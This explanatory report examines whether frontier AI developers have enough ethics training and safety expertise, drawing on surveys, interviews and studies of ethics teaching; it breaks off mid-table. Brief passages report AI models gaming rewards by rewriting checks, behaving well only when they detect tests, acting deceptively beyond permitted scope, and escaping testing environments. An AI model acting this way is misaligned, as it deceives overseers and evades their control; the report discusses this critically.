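# Do AI developers have the ethics training and safety expertise to release powerful systems?

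## What is the concern about the people who build AI?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They do not need government approval to release a model in the United States. Each company runs its own safety checks and decides for itself whether a model is ready. Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI* described this arrangement in October 2026 while reporting a proposal to end it. These decisions therefore depend heavily on what the people inside the companies know and how much weight they give to the harm a bad release could do to strangers. Critics say these people have too little training in ethics and too little experience of preventing disasters.

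In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to the researchers he trained, Yoshua Bengio (2026) wrote that "none of the companies are prepared to build AI safely" and asked staff who put safety first to quit. Bengio is a computer scientist at the University of Montreal whose research on neural networks underlies today's models. He has a stake in the matter because he founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build a safer kind of AI, and he uses the letter to invite readers to join such efforts. But some of the people he was addressing seem to share his fears. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by the news site Axios about seven weeks later, Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen sources who described a widening gap between what the newest models can do and what humans can control. Inc. Russia pointed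 out that outsiders can't check how serious the danger is because the companies keep the details of unreleased models secret.

### Three explanations

Developers could be "not prepared" in several ways. They may not know enough to build safe systems. They may know enough but have financial and competitive incentives to ignore it. Or the people who know may lack the power to stop a release. One company can have all of these problems, but it helps to distinguish them because a remedy for one can fail to fix another.

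Bengio points to a lack of knowledge in CBS News' *We're racing towards huge dangers*, an interview from November 2026. He said that the companies "don't really know how to deal with the misalignment problem", meaning the problem of building AIs that do things that are bad for people. Teaching can fix a lack of knowledge only if somebody already has the knowledge. A developer who tests a model carelessly can learn to test it properly, but nobody can take a course in reliably controlling a system more intelligent than its makers, because on Bengio's account no one yet knows how to do it. That kind of ignorance calls for research, and perhaps for waiting until the research succeeds.

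If the problem is incentives, more teaching will achieve very little, because engineers can understand the danger and still face the same pressures. Bengio told the *Financial Times* in 2025, according to TechSpot, that the race between the leading labs pushes them to work on capability at the expense of safety research. Changing the incentives would help, such as through legal liability for harm or rules that hold back every competitor at the same time.

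These two explanations are harder to tell apart in a real person than in theory. Bengio admits in his letter that for years he played down colleagues' warnings and fell into "motivated reasoning", believing what allowed him to keep doing work he loved. He was one of the most knowledgeable people in the field and had access to every argument he now finds convincing, but his attachment to the work kept him from taking them seriously. An outsider watching him at the time might easily have mistaken this for ignorance and thought he needed more information.

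Lack of authority is a separate concern. In June 2024 eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns about risk. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* fairly criticized the signatories for giving few details about those concerns. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned with a letter, quoted in Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, about "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He did not say exactly why he was leaving, so his letter is weak evidence about any particular decision, but it does describe someone who had the values and found it difficult to act on them.

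People in that position need the power to refuse. A company could let its safety reviewers block a launch, or a law could protect employees who speak out. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, told Gosier (2026) in *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic 'Oath' for Developers* that she wants AI engineering to become a licensed profession, partly so that engineers could reject an order without having to resign. So far, employees have mostly refused by resigning. Gizmodo published a long list of departures among OpenAI's safety leaders between May 2024 and 2026, though some of those people may have left for ordinary reasons. Resigning is a poor veto because the company can still go ahead with the launch after the person who objected has left.

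### Ethics training and safety expertise

Complaints about developers' "ethics" often mix ethics training with safety expertise, though a person can have plenty of one and almost none of the other. Ethics training is meant to help people notice, reason about and act on the moral consequences of their work. Safety expertise is skill in finding and preventing serious harm. People may learn it in AI research or in older fields such as aviation, nuclear power and medicine.

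Sharma, in a 2025 article in the *Washington University Law Review*, uses the COVID-19 pandemic to show why ethics training and safety expertise both matter. When the virus overwhelmed hospitals in 2020, developers produced hundreds of AI tools within months to diagnose patients, predict its spread and help with care. Some teams built, tested and deployed a tool within four weeks. Researchers later found "basic errors" in how the tools had been trained or tested and concluded that none was ready for real patients, although hospitals were already using them. Sharma faults both the bad engineering and the decision to market a half-finished product to desperate customers.

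Two people might work on a project of this kind. The first is a doctor turned developer who took every ethics course her medical school offered. She asks whether patients have consented to the use of their scans, and she worries about who will suffer if the tool gets a diagnosis wrong. But she has no safety expertise, and she does not notice that all the healthy lung scans in the training data came from children. The program has therefore learned to tell children from adults instead of healthy people from sick ones, and its wrong diagnoses will hurt people.

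Her colleague has tested medical devices for twenty years. He finds the flaw in an afternoon and records it on the correct form. Then he helps the sales team word the brochure so that no hospital will think to ask about it. His safety expertise is excellent. He just doesn't regard the patients as his business, and nobody ever taught him to. (Whether a course would have changed him is another matter.)

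The same split appears in frontier AI. People without technical skill can see that a company shouldn't expose the public to a model that deceives them, but designing a test for deception that the model cannot recognise as a test takes a great deal of technical skill.

Safety culture, unlike either kind of training, belongs to an organisation. It is the set of shared habits that decide how the organisation treats warnings, mistakes and deadlines. A company could hire someone with both kinds of training and still ignore her if she raises a problem the week before a launch. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), complained about the company's culture when he resigned in May 2024. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported his view that the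 company's priorities had gone wrong.

### How a company releases a model

How much a person's knowledge matters depends on their role in the release process. Companies differ in the details and publish only some of them, but releases generally follow the same steps.

The concern starts with how models are trained. Developers feed a model enormous quantities of text and other data, then refine it with reinforcement learning, a method in which the model earns rewards for completing tasks or passing tests. Executives decide how much to spend and roughly what to build, but researchers and engineers choose the data, the tasks and the definition of success. These choices look technical but can have serious consequences. For example, if engineers reward a model whenever a piece of software passes its automated checks, a model that secretly rewrites the checks earns the same reward as one that fixes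 the software. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that employees who spoke to Axios worried that reinforcement learning can teach advanced systems to game their rewards and get around guardrails.

The next stage is evaluation, which means running structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. One evaluation might measure whether a model can break into a computer network, and another whether it stays within the permissions its user gave it. The company's own testers do most of this work, sometimes with people or organisations from outside the company, called third-party evaluators. They must decide which dangers to look for, how hard to push the model and which results should alarm them.

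Developers also have to decide how much to trust a good test result. In his CBS interview, Bengio compared current methods to speed detectors on a motorway, because drivers learn where the detectors are and slow down only there. Models that can tell they are being tested may likewise behave well only during the test. Developers therefore can't tell from a good score alone whether a model is safe or just recognised the test.

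The developer then writes up its findings in a system card, the report it publishes with a model on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. The staff who write it choose which results to include and how to describe the doubtful ones. People outside the company will learn about the model's dangers mostly from this document, so the writers' judgement matters a good deal. But if the card comes out on launch day, outside readers see it too late to object to the launch.

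Before a model is released, an internal safety committee reviews the evidence. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, OpenAI in 2025 put all of its safety governance under its committee, the Safety Advisory Group, chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at the company for five years. OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to judge whether a model is too risky to release, as Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* explained. These written rules leave plenty to interpret, so the committee still has to judge whether the tests were good enough and whether the safeguards will hold once the public can use the model. The group's leaders serve one-year terms, which a spokesperson said would balance continuity with fresh perspectives, but a short term also gives a chair less time to build the standing needed to say no to a release.

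Finally, executives consider the committee's advice, sales forecasts and rivals' recent releases, and decide. Sometimes they choose caution. In late September 2026, OpenAI held back a new model after tests found that it was deceptive and acted outside its permitted scope. Yet employees at OpenAI and Anthropic fear that their executives have lost touch with how severe the risks are, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models*. Their fear is understandable, because engineers and testers see the model's behaviour first hand, while executives mostly see summaries, and people choose what to leave out at each stage.

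AI models can be dangerous before they are released. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe, and unreleased models have already broken out of their testing environments and hacked their way around the internet. Some of the most important decisions therefore come before release, when a team chooses to train or test a model. Some employees now want companies to stop training more capable models.

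### Who raises the concern, and who rejects it

Former employees have been the loudest critics. One of them, David Robinson, led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and resigned in October 2026 over what he called a broken culture, according to Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'*. Academics outside the companies have raised related concerns. Chinmayi Sharma, for example, argues that AI engineers "either do not know how to, or are told not to, build better systems". Professional bodies have had a similar concern for longer. The Association for Computing Machinery tells members in its code of ethics to work only in areas where they are competent, but people can build AI models without being members.

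The critics agree on the problem but propose different remedies. Bengio wants safety-minded people to leave the companies, though he grants that there are reasons to stay, since employees have far more information and resources than the public. Sharma wants to give those people more power inside the companies. Geoffrey Hinton, who contributed to the early research on neural networks, wants developers to be required to prove to a federal regulator that a model is safe, much as drug companies must with a new medicine.

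Those who reject the concern also disagree among themselves. Some deny the danger. President Trump calls it a "hoax", according to The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, has called the fears a distraction, although he also said that the labs would have to shut down if their models proved unsafe. The developers cannot deny the danger, and mostly don't try to. Their position is that it is real and that they are competent to handle it. Anthropic's draft share prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to a Reuters report quoted in Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*.

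AI developers can point to their own history in their defense. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* noted that former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic and cited concerns about governance when they left. OpenAI has talked openly about the risks of its goal since it began, and in 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. This history makes it hard to claim that developers never thought about the consequences of their work, but it is a much weaker answer to the concern about their incentives. A 2024 essay in Lawfare used the same record against OpenAI, arguing that the company had failed to act on the beliefs it professed.

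Developers also say that they employ specialists and listen to them. OpenAI told reporters that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and that it is working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring. By November 2026 it had introduced Control Room, a system that lets staff track and quickly stop the computing jobs that models run inside the company. These are substantial measures, and a company run by people indifferent to safety probably wouldn't take them. Bengio replies that this safety work does not slow the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main aim of making the next model easier to ship.

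The developers' most interesting argument is that they learn things from a system's use that no prior training could teach them. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI releases systems and strengthens the safeguards when problems emerge, an approach it calls iterative deployment. No ethics course or laboratory test can cover everything that millions of people will ask a general-purpose model to do. Sharma's own article lends this some support, since she observes that curious users are bound to push such systems into tasks they are badly suited to. A developer who releases a modest model first can find those tasks while the damage is still small.

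The strength of this argument depends on the damage staying small. A company can learn from a chatbot that gives bad advice and fix it, but it could not learn from a failure that killed everyone. Bengio holds that no risk of catastrophe is acceptable. Both sides could therefore agree on what a developer learned from its past releases and still disagree about whether it should risk another.

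## What do AI developers learn about ethics and safety?

Nobody needs a particular degree to build an AI system. Most people who do it for a living studied computer science or a related field, and many researchers have doctorates. Others taught themselves. Rizvi, Bolds and colleagues (2025) found all of these backgrounds among the sixteen makers of robots, chatbots and similar systems they interviewed for *I Hadn't Thought About That*. Eleven had doctorates, four had bachelor's degrees and one had no degree.

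How much ethics teaching AI developers must take depends on how they learned the field. An undergraduate may have to take an ethics course. A doctoral student spends years on supervised research, and the ethics training that universities give researchers mostly covers how to conduct research, such as getting consent and handling data properly. Someone who learned from online videos has no requirements to meet, though they may study ethics on their own.

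### What computing degrees require

In the United States, outside bodies accredit degrees that meet their standards. Goldenkoff and Cech, who study how engineers learn about their responsibilities to the public, quoted in The Conversation the rule that accredited engineering programmes must "include topics related to professional and ethical responsibilities". A department could meet that rule with a semester of moral philosophy or an afternoon on the professional code of conduct. Universities can also teach computing without accreditation.

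The Association for Computing Machinery and two other societies publish guidelines for computer science degrees, and the 2023 edition treats "Society, Ethics, and the Profession" as a main area of the subject. But universities don't have to follow them. In *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S*, Muzny, Ithier and colleagues (2026) found no record of any university that had applied the guidelines to its whole curriculum.

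Estimates of how many degrees require ethics vary with what researchers count. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (Dougherty, 2026) cites two recent studies. Weichert and colleagues found that 33% of 250 programmes required a separate course in computing ethics, but they did not count ethics taught inside technical courses. Barkhuff and Zegura counted both and found that 55% of 100 American bachelor's programmes required ethics.

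*Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), a survey of computer science students in Canada and the United States about their job searches, reports more widespread ethics requirements. Among the universities that supplied most of the respondents, 56% required a separate ethics course, and all but one of the rest included ethics in compulsory modules. However, these universities were included because their students answered the survey, so they may not be typical. Barkhuff and Zegura's figure is probably a better guide to American degrees in general, and it implies that nearly half of them require no ethics.

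AI degrees are newer and have spread quickly. Muzny and colleagues searched 569 American institutions, which produce 86% of the country's computer science graduates, and found 73 AI majors in April 2026, up from 62 at the end of January. All 66 majors whose requirements they could analyse included a compulsory course in general AI or machine learning, but only a little over a third required one in AI ethics. Just under a quarter of the 87 AI minors did. These counts leave out any ethics that lecturers teach within technical courses, but there may not be much of it. Dougherty cites an earlier study by Saltz and colleagues that found ethics-related content in only 12% of technical machine learning courses.

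All these figures cover recent degrees, but many people who now run training teams graduated years ago. Dougherty traces the modern push for ethics in computing courses to the mid-2010s, after some widely reported failures of automated systems, so an engineer who graduated in 2012 would have missed nearly all of it.

### Ethics inside technical courses

One reason for that push was a suspicion that separate ethics courses did not carry over into students' technical work. A student could write a good essay on privacy and then design an intrusive database without connecting the two. To address this, philosophers and computer scientists in Harvard's Embedded EthiCS programme design short units together and teach them within existing technical courses. Stanford has a similar programme. A unit usually takes one class or less and uses the technical material students are already learning.

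Dougherty, who teaches at the United States Military Academy, shows how this could work even in the most abstract part of the subject. According to Rice's theorem, a standard result in the theory of computing, no single procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has a given property, if the property concerns what the program does and some programs have it while others don't. An instructor who has just proved this can spend fifteen minutes asking which real products are claimed to do it. Dougherty's examples include automated content moderation and tools that verify whether an AI system is aligned. The theorem doesn't rule out a proof that one particular program is safe, so students also have to work out where it applies. The exercise should make them better at judging sales claims.

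Dougherty also wants students to write a short commentary beside each exercise on reductions, in which a computer scientist turns one problem into another that is easier to study or solve. The commentary would explain what a similar reduction would lose in the real world. For example, a company that uses software to sort job applicants has reduced hiring to a classification problem. The software uses only what its designers chose to measure, so if they measured how closely applicants resemble past employees, it doesn't take into account whether those employees got their jobs fairly.

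Lecturers often object that their courses are already too full to add ethics. Dougherty replies that ethics has been added to equally crowded courses in machine learning and software engineering. That shows embedded ethics is feasible, but students can't learn very much from a unit short enough to fit into a packed course.

Fiesler, Garrett and Beard analysed more than 100 syllabuses for technology ethics courses and found that the most common topics were law and policy, privacy and surveillance, and the social effects of AI and data science. These topics would help an engineer decide whether an app should record its users' locations, but would be of little use in testing whether a model hides its abilities from its testers.

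### What students and developers say they lack

Goldenkoff and Cech interviewed more than 60 master's students in electrical engineering and computer science at a top American engineering programme. Most recognised that AI could do harm and gave examples, such as racial bias or military use. But when asked whether they felt equipped to respond to an unethical situation, they often said no. One student asked the interviewer who they were supposed to go to. A moral philosophy seminar might not fill this gap in practical knowledge, because the student had already noticed that something could go wrong and wanted to know what to do next.

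About a third of the same students saw ethics classes as a formality, and some of them may have picked this up from their teachers. Goldenkoff and Cech cite a 2018 study in which more than a quarter of the 50-odd engineering professors interviewed regarded ethics and social effects as outside "real" engineering. In a study published in 2014, Cech followed 326 engineering students at four American colleges and found that their concern for their ethical responsibilities fell during their degrees and did not recover once they started work. Students can apparently learn from a degree that ethics is unimportant even if no course teaches this.

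Working developers report similar gaps. In 2022 a research team held 45-minute interviews with 40 AI developers recruited worldwide through LinkedIn. Only three knew nothing of the ethical debates in their field, and 32 could discuss particular issues in some detail. In the previous five years, 27 had been unsure of the right thing to do with a dataset or model. When asked where they had gone or would go for help, 15 named colleagues, 11 named managers, and nine said there was nowhere to go. Nobody mentioned consulting a code of ethics, although nearly a hundred had been written for AI by then.

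Eleven of the 40 interviewees had received no ethics training. Twelve had received some at university, but only one of them had taken a whole course on ethics. Sixteen had received some at work, mostly on rules for data security, privacy and research integrity. All 38 who were asked thought developers should have ethics training, but many disliked the idea of more courses and would rather have an expert available during their daily work. People who volunteer for an interview about ethics are probably more interested in it than their colleagues, so awareness among developers generally may be lower. The interviews also ended just before ChatGPT was released, and developers have since had much more public debate to learn from.

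A more recent survey by Evans and Maris (2026) points to the same difficulty in turning principles into designs. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) reports that the survey's participants felt confident about some professional tasks but much less confident about turning an ethical requirement into a system feature. They asked for practice rather than theory, realistic and complicated cases, and concrete tools.

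Prégent and Grinbaum built a three-hour training session around these wishes. In one exercise, engineers work on a fictional self-driving taxi. On a rainy evening it pulls into a crowded hospital entrance to collect an elderly patient and blocks an ambulance. On another trip it drives away with a passenger's medication locked in the boot, and the company's software records a hardware fault. The engineers must identify what went wrong ethically and then choose no more than eight changes to the system, so they have to decide what matters most.

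The researchers tried out their material in eleven sessions with different audiences, including a group of fifteen AI researchers and engineers in Serbia. Participants readily raised ethical concerns but struggled to propose remedies. Technical experts sometimes focused on one engineering problem in a scenario and neglected the rest. These observations were informal, and nobody measured how much the participants learned, but the observations are consistent with what the developers say about themselves.

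Some developers consider ethics to be someone else's job. Rizvi and colleagues interviewed and surveyed sixteen participants twice each, partly to find out whether they had thought about autistic users. Twelve had not considered the specific needs of people with autism or similar conditions. When asked about the broader impact of their work, most did not discuss its effects on later researchers or on how people expect one another to communicate. Some of the AI specialists said that they worked on machine learning and that bias and accessibility were a job for the interface designers or the product team. Sixteen people are too few to show how common this attitude is. Dividing the work this way would be reasonable if the product team had the expertise and the time, but the obstacle participants mentioned most often was their organisation's priorities.

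None of this research looks specifically at frontier developers, and it covers some parts of the world much better than others. *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI* (2025), a survey of people in AI development roles, found that familiarity with ethics principles varied by role and region. Of the 411 participants who gave their location, 201 were in North America and only 16 in Asia. The survey is therefore weak evidence about developers in China, which has some of the most advanced AI companies outside the United States.

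### What AI experts know about safety research

People can have long, successful careers in machine learning without reading the AI safety literature. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to measure how many experts know its basic ideas. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.) He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 replied. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. They rated their familiarity with a list of terms, from "never heard of it" to "know it well".

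| Term | Rough meaning | Share who had never heard of it or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | How to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways to supervise AI systems as they become more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as staying switched on | 63% |
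| Coherent extrapolated volition | A proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% |
| Logistic regression | A simple statistical method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes | 2% |
| Markov random fields | A way to represent how many uncertain quantities depend on one another | 41% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | Choosing the model that makes the smallest errors on its training data | 43% |

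The gap is large, but the bottom row is a reason to interpret it cautiously. Empirical risk minimisation is the principle behind much of modern machine learning, yet 43% of these experts claimed no more than a passing acquaintance with the term. Presumably many of them use the method all the time without calling it that. The same may be true of some safety ideas. Although 63% were unfamiliar with "instrumental convergence", 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs, which is close to what the term means. These figures therefore probably overstate how many experts have never considered these ideas, although not knowing a problem's name does make it harder to find the research on it.

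They are also easy to misquote. Field writes in his abstract that only 21% of experts had "heard of" instrumental convergence, but in his results, 21% is the share who knew it fairly well or better.

Experts seem better informed when the question is broader. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) surveyed machine learning specialists about "AI safety", defined to include making systems more robust and trustworthy. Only 3% were not at all familiar with it, and 15% were very familiar. 68% wanted the field to give safety higher priority, compared with 47% in a similar 2016 survey, though the two surveys may have defined safety differently. The machine learning community seems to have accepted that safety matters some time before most of its members learned much about the more worrying theories.

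### Does knowing more make experts worry more?

Field found that the experts least familiar with safety concepts were also the least concerned. Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of the others. Experts more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was weak (−0.23), which means that differences in familiarity account for about 5% of the variation in the answers. Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

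This may be so, but the correlation doesn't show it. People who already worry about AI have a reason to read about AI safety, and people who think the worry is silly have better things to do. People who can explain what it means to have Saturn in the seventh house are more likely than average to believe in astrology, but this doesn't show that sceptics would come round if they studied it. (Nor does it show that safety research is like astrology. The correlation would look much the same whether the research was right or wrong.)

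Field's recruitment method makes the problem worse. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship for people who wanted to work on AI risk, so they were very likely to be both knowledgeable and concerned. On a five-point scale of agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. There were only about ten safety researchers, but ten people at one extreme can produce much of a weak correlation in a sample of 111. The response rate was also about 10%, and the experts who responded may differ from those who didn't.

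Field also ran a small experiment. He randomly assigned participants to read one of four short passages, so any difference between the groups afterwards would have been good evidence that reading changes minds. Three passages were warnings about technology, by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly overall, but not by enough to establish that the passages had any effect. This doesn't show that learning makes no difference either, because only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each passage, and five minutes' reading is unlikely to overturn a view that an expert has held for years.

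### Safety courses outside the universities

People who want to learn about AI safety have often had to look outside their degree. Charities and independent research groups now offer them courses and fellowships. BlueDot Impact runs online courses in which small groups discuss set readings. ARENA, a programme in London, teaches programmers practical skills for safety research, such as examining what happens inside a neural network. MATS pairs each participant with an experienced researcher for a project lasting several months.

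Field carried out his survey during a summer at one of these programmes, the ERA fellowship in Cambridge, with its funding and a mentor from the University of Denver. The fellowship is closer to an apprenticeship than to a lecture course, and it gives participants practice in designing a study and defending its conclusions. But the safety researchers in Field's sample knew less than other experts about some standard machine learning concepts. Someone who has read widely about the dangers of future AI may still struggle to find faults in a current system.

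These programmes select from applicants, most of whom apply because they already take the danger seriously. The programmes can supply a company with safety researchers, but they do much less for engineers who think the danger is exaggerated, and who may decide what behaviour the next model is rewarded for.

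## Does training or background change what developers build?

An ethics course or a safety fellowship can make an AI system safer only if a developer notices a problem, judges it serious, intends to act on it, and then does. Even then, a well-intended change may not make the system safer.

Developers can recognize an ethical problem and object to it without changing the outcome. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution during them. The excess pollution caused an estimated 59 early deaths in the United States. Some software engineers raised objections with their managers but did not take their concerns to the authorities (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018, *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*). These engineers had already noticed the problem and judged it serious, so a course on why cheating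 an emissions test is wrong would have taught them little.

Most research on ethics teaching looks at its early effects, because it is easy to give students a questionnaire at the end of a class. Almost no studies have followed students into jobs to check what they build, which is much harder.

### Noticing a problem

*Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* summarises several universities' tests of their embedded ethics units. When Grosz and colleagues surveyed students after Harvard's Embedded EthiCS pilot, 85% agreed that the session had made them more interested in the moral issues it covered. In 2022, Horton and colleagues asked first-year students how interested they were in ethics and technology and how confident they felt about dealing with ethical problems, then compared the answers with the same students' earlier ones. Scores rose when a technical course included an ethics unit.

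In a 2023 follow-up by the same team, the first unit again had a benefit, but students who had several units in one semester did not become more confident than those who had one. Scores fell between semesters, and a new unit brought them back to roughly their earlier level. Embedded ethics therefore seems to have a real effect that fades without regular new units.

But these surveys record how students rate themselves, and confidence is a doubtful measure of ethical skill. A good course might even lower students' confidence by showing them how hard the problems are. Students can also usually tell which answers their lecturers want.

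A more recent experiment looked at ethical sensitivity, the ability to recognise that a situation raises a moral question. In *Ethics Training Agents*, Seo, Jang and colleagues (2026) adapted a tabletop game that industry teams use to find ethical problems in their products. Students discussed a technology in groups with several chatbots, each with a different ethical outlook, while another chatbot moderated. Each group first listed the people the technology might affect. Each participant then wrote a review of the product from the point of view of one of these people. Finally, the group chose the most pressing problems and proposed solutions. The activity took about 75 minutes, the length of a normal class.

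Seo and colleagues report a positive influence on the ethical sensitivity of the 45 science and engineering undergraduates who took part. The chatbots also address a practical difficulty, since role-play normally needs a skilled person to run each group and its quality varies between groups. But a single session can't show whether students will be any more sensitive a year later, and the drop in Horton's scores between semesters is a reason to doubt it. The format also gives students a lot of help, since they will probably think of a few people a product could hurt if a moderator asks them to, but at work they may have to think of the question themselves.

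### Judging it and deciding what to do

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) intends its code of ethics to serve as a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara and colleagues tested whether it does. They recruited 63 students from a software engineering course, who earned extra credit, and paid a research company to find 105 American developers with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined starting work as the lead developer at a fictional company. About half read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The others read that it rested on the ACM code, and were given a short version and a link to the full text.

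Everyone then considered the same 11 dilemmas in random order, and for each one chose between two actions or said they were unsure. Most of the dilemmas came from questions that programmers had posted on an online forum, on topics such as collecting users' data and being honest with customers. In one, a developer could take company data home on a personal hard drive or stay late to finish the work at the office.

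Seeing the code of ethics made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers on any of the 11 dilemmas. The result stayed the same when the researchers excluded two students who were shown the code but apparently hadn't looked at it.

In a dilemma resembling the Volkswagen case, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code of ethics appear to have been willing to write software that evades a test, compared with 21 of the 56 who hadn't. The table of answers doesn't label the options, but only one reading fits the paper's other figures. Together, that is two-fifths of a group of experienced developers, which is a lot considering that 100 of the 105 said ethical behaviour was important for success in an organisation.

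The study is good evidence that giving developers a code won't greatly change their decisions, but it doesn't show that codes have no effect. With groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a change of 10 or 15 percentage points on a single question. The control group had also heard that their company cared about ethics, so the study compared the code with a more general encouragement to behave well. McNamara and colleagues note that several experiments in other fields found that people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, while others found no effect.

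It also tested a document rather than teaching. Reading a code of ethics for a few minutes gives someone far less chance to learn than spending a semester on difficult cases. Even a semester may not be enough. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* describes a study by Hedayati-Mehdiabadi in which few students taking a computing ethics course used the ethical theories from class when they worked through hypothetical scenarios.

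News stories may influence developers' decisions more than ethical principles do. After the dilemmas, McNamara and colleagues asked participants whether any had reminded them of something in the news. Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, and none of them had been willing to write the test-evading software. Students who did not mention it were significantly more willing. Scandals like this would be easy to teach, since the software industry has had many. However, the researchers did not randomly assign students to learn about the scandal. Students who follow news about corporate fraud may already be more scrupulous, or they may have recognized what the question was testing. Seo and colleagues also caution that teaching through disasters may lead students to see ethics as something for rare emergencies and not for ordinary design work.

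All these answers are about imaginary situations. McNamara and colleagues had first tried asking software researchers in person about real ethical decisions they had made, but found that people might not remember those decisions or feel comfortable discussing them. Nobody in the experiment faced a real manager or deadline, so even a large effect on their answers would not have shown what they would do at work.

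### Acting on it

In a 2013 draft, *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, looked for studies that measured behaviour directly and found very few. He reviewed two laboratory studies of honesty and two sets of data on students' donations to charity. Together they suggested that ethics teaching had no overall effect, though he thought there was too little research to draw a conclusion. In his other work, professional ethicists, who have had more ethics training than almost anyone, appeared to behave no better than people from similar backgrounds.

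Schwitzgebel later ran a larger study with fellow philosophers Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer. *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020) examined whether students bought less meat after a class on the ethics of eating it. Singer, who is famous for his arguments against eating meat, and Cokelet predicted that students would buy substantially less. Schwitzgebel predicted no detectable change.

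The study involved 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses. For one week, some discussion groups studied the ethics of eating meat while the others studied the ethics of giving to charity. Students in the meat groups read a short article arguing that it is wrong to eat meat from factory farms, could watch a related video, and discussed the argument for 50 minutes. The charity groups did the same with an article arguing that it is wrong to spend money on luxuries when that money could save someone's life.

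The researchers then obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for the 495 students who had paid with their student cards. They focused on purchases of at least $4.99, because students who buy a small snack are rarely choosing whether to eat meat. Before the class, 52% of these purchases contained meat in both groups. Afterwards, the figure fell to 45% among students who had studied meat and stayed at 52% among those who had studied charity. The fall seems to have come from many students eating a little less meat, as the researchers could identify only one who had apparently become a vegetarian. They saw no sign of the effect fading over several weeks, though they had too few receipts to be sure.

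A second study, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, involved 730 students and found much the same. Among students who took the class, the share of larger purchases containing meat fell from 51% to 42%, while it stayed constant among those who did not. Those figures come from only 113 of the students, but a second similar result considerably strengthens the evidence that ethics teaching can change what people do.

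It is less clear which part of the teaching changed what students bought. The 2020 study was controlled, but the researchers couldn't fully randomise it. Students joined their groups more or less at random in only some courses. The teaching assistants chose which topic to teach, and all those who chose meat were vegetarians. Students may have found the argument convincing, or they may have liked their teacher and wanted to try what she ate. Their stated opinions about meat were only weakly related to what they bought (a correlation of −0.13), which suggests that the argument may not explain the whole change.

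The researchers had also planned a test in which every student received a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant. In each condition, 18 students, about 10% of those who used their vouchers, bought a meal without meat. Students redeemed only a third of the vouchers, so the test could have missed a modest effect.

The charity groups were meant only as a comparison for the meat groups, but they also took an ethics class, and it didn't make them more willing to give up luxuries. They were slightly less willing than students who had studied meat. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that some may have reacted against having their spending challenged. An ethics class may have no effect, or even backfire, when following its conclusion would mean giving up a lot.

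The meat studies show that an hour of teaching can influence a small, private choice, but they provide little evidence about the harder choices that AI safety can require, which other people can overrule. A student at a lunch counter decides alone, many times a month, and gives up little by choosing the vegetarian option. An engineer who thinks a model needs another month of testing has to persuade a manager and hold up dozens of colleagues, and she may get only one chance.

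### Choosing where to work

For many developers, choosing a job is the first decision in which acting on their ethics could mean giving something up. In the *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* survey, 129 students and recent graduates, nearly all from universities that taught some ethics, ranked ethical concerns last among six considerations in choosing a job.

| Consideration | Average rank (1 is most important) |
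|---|---|
| Pay | 2.31 |
| Professional development | 3.26 |
| Work-life balance | 3.38 |
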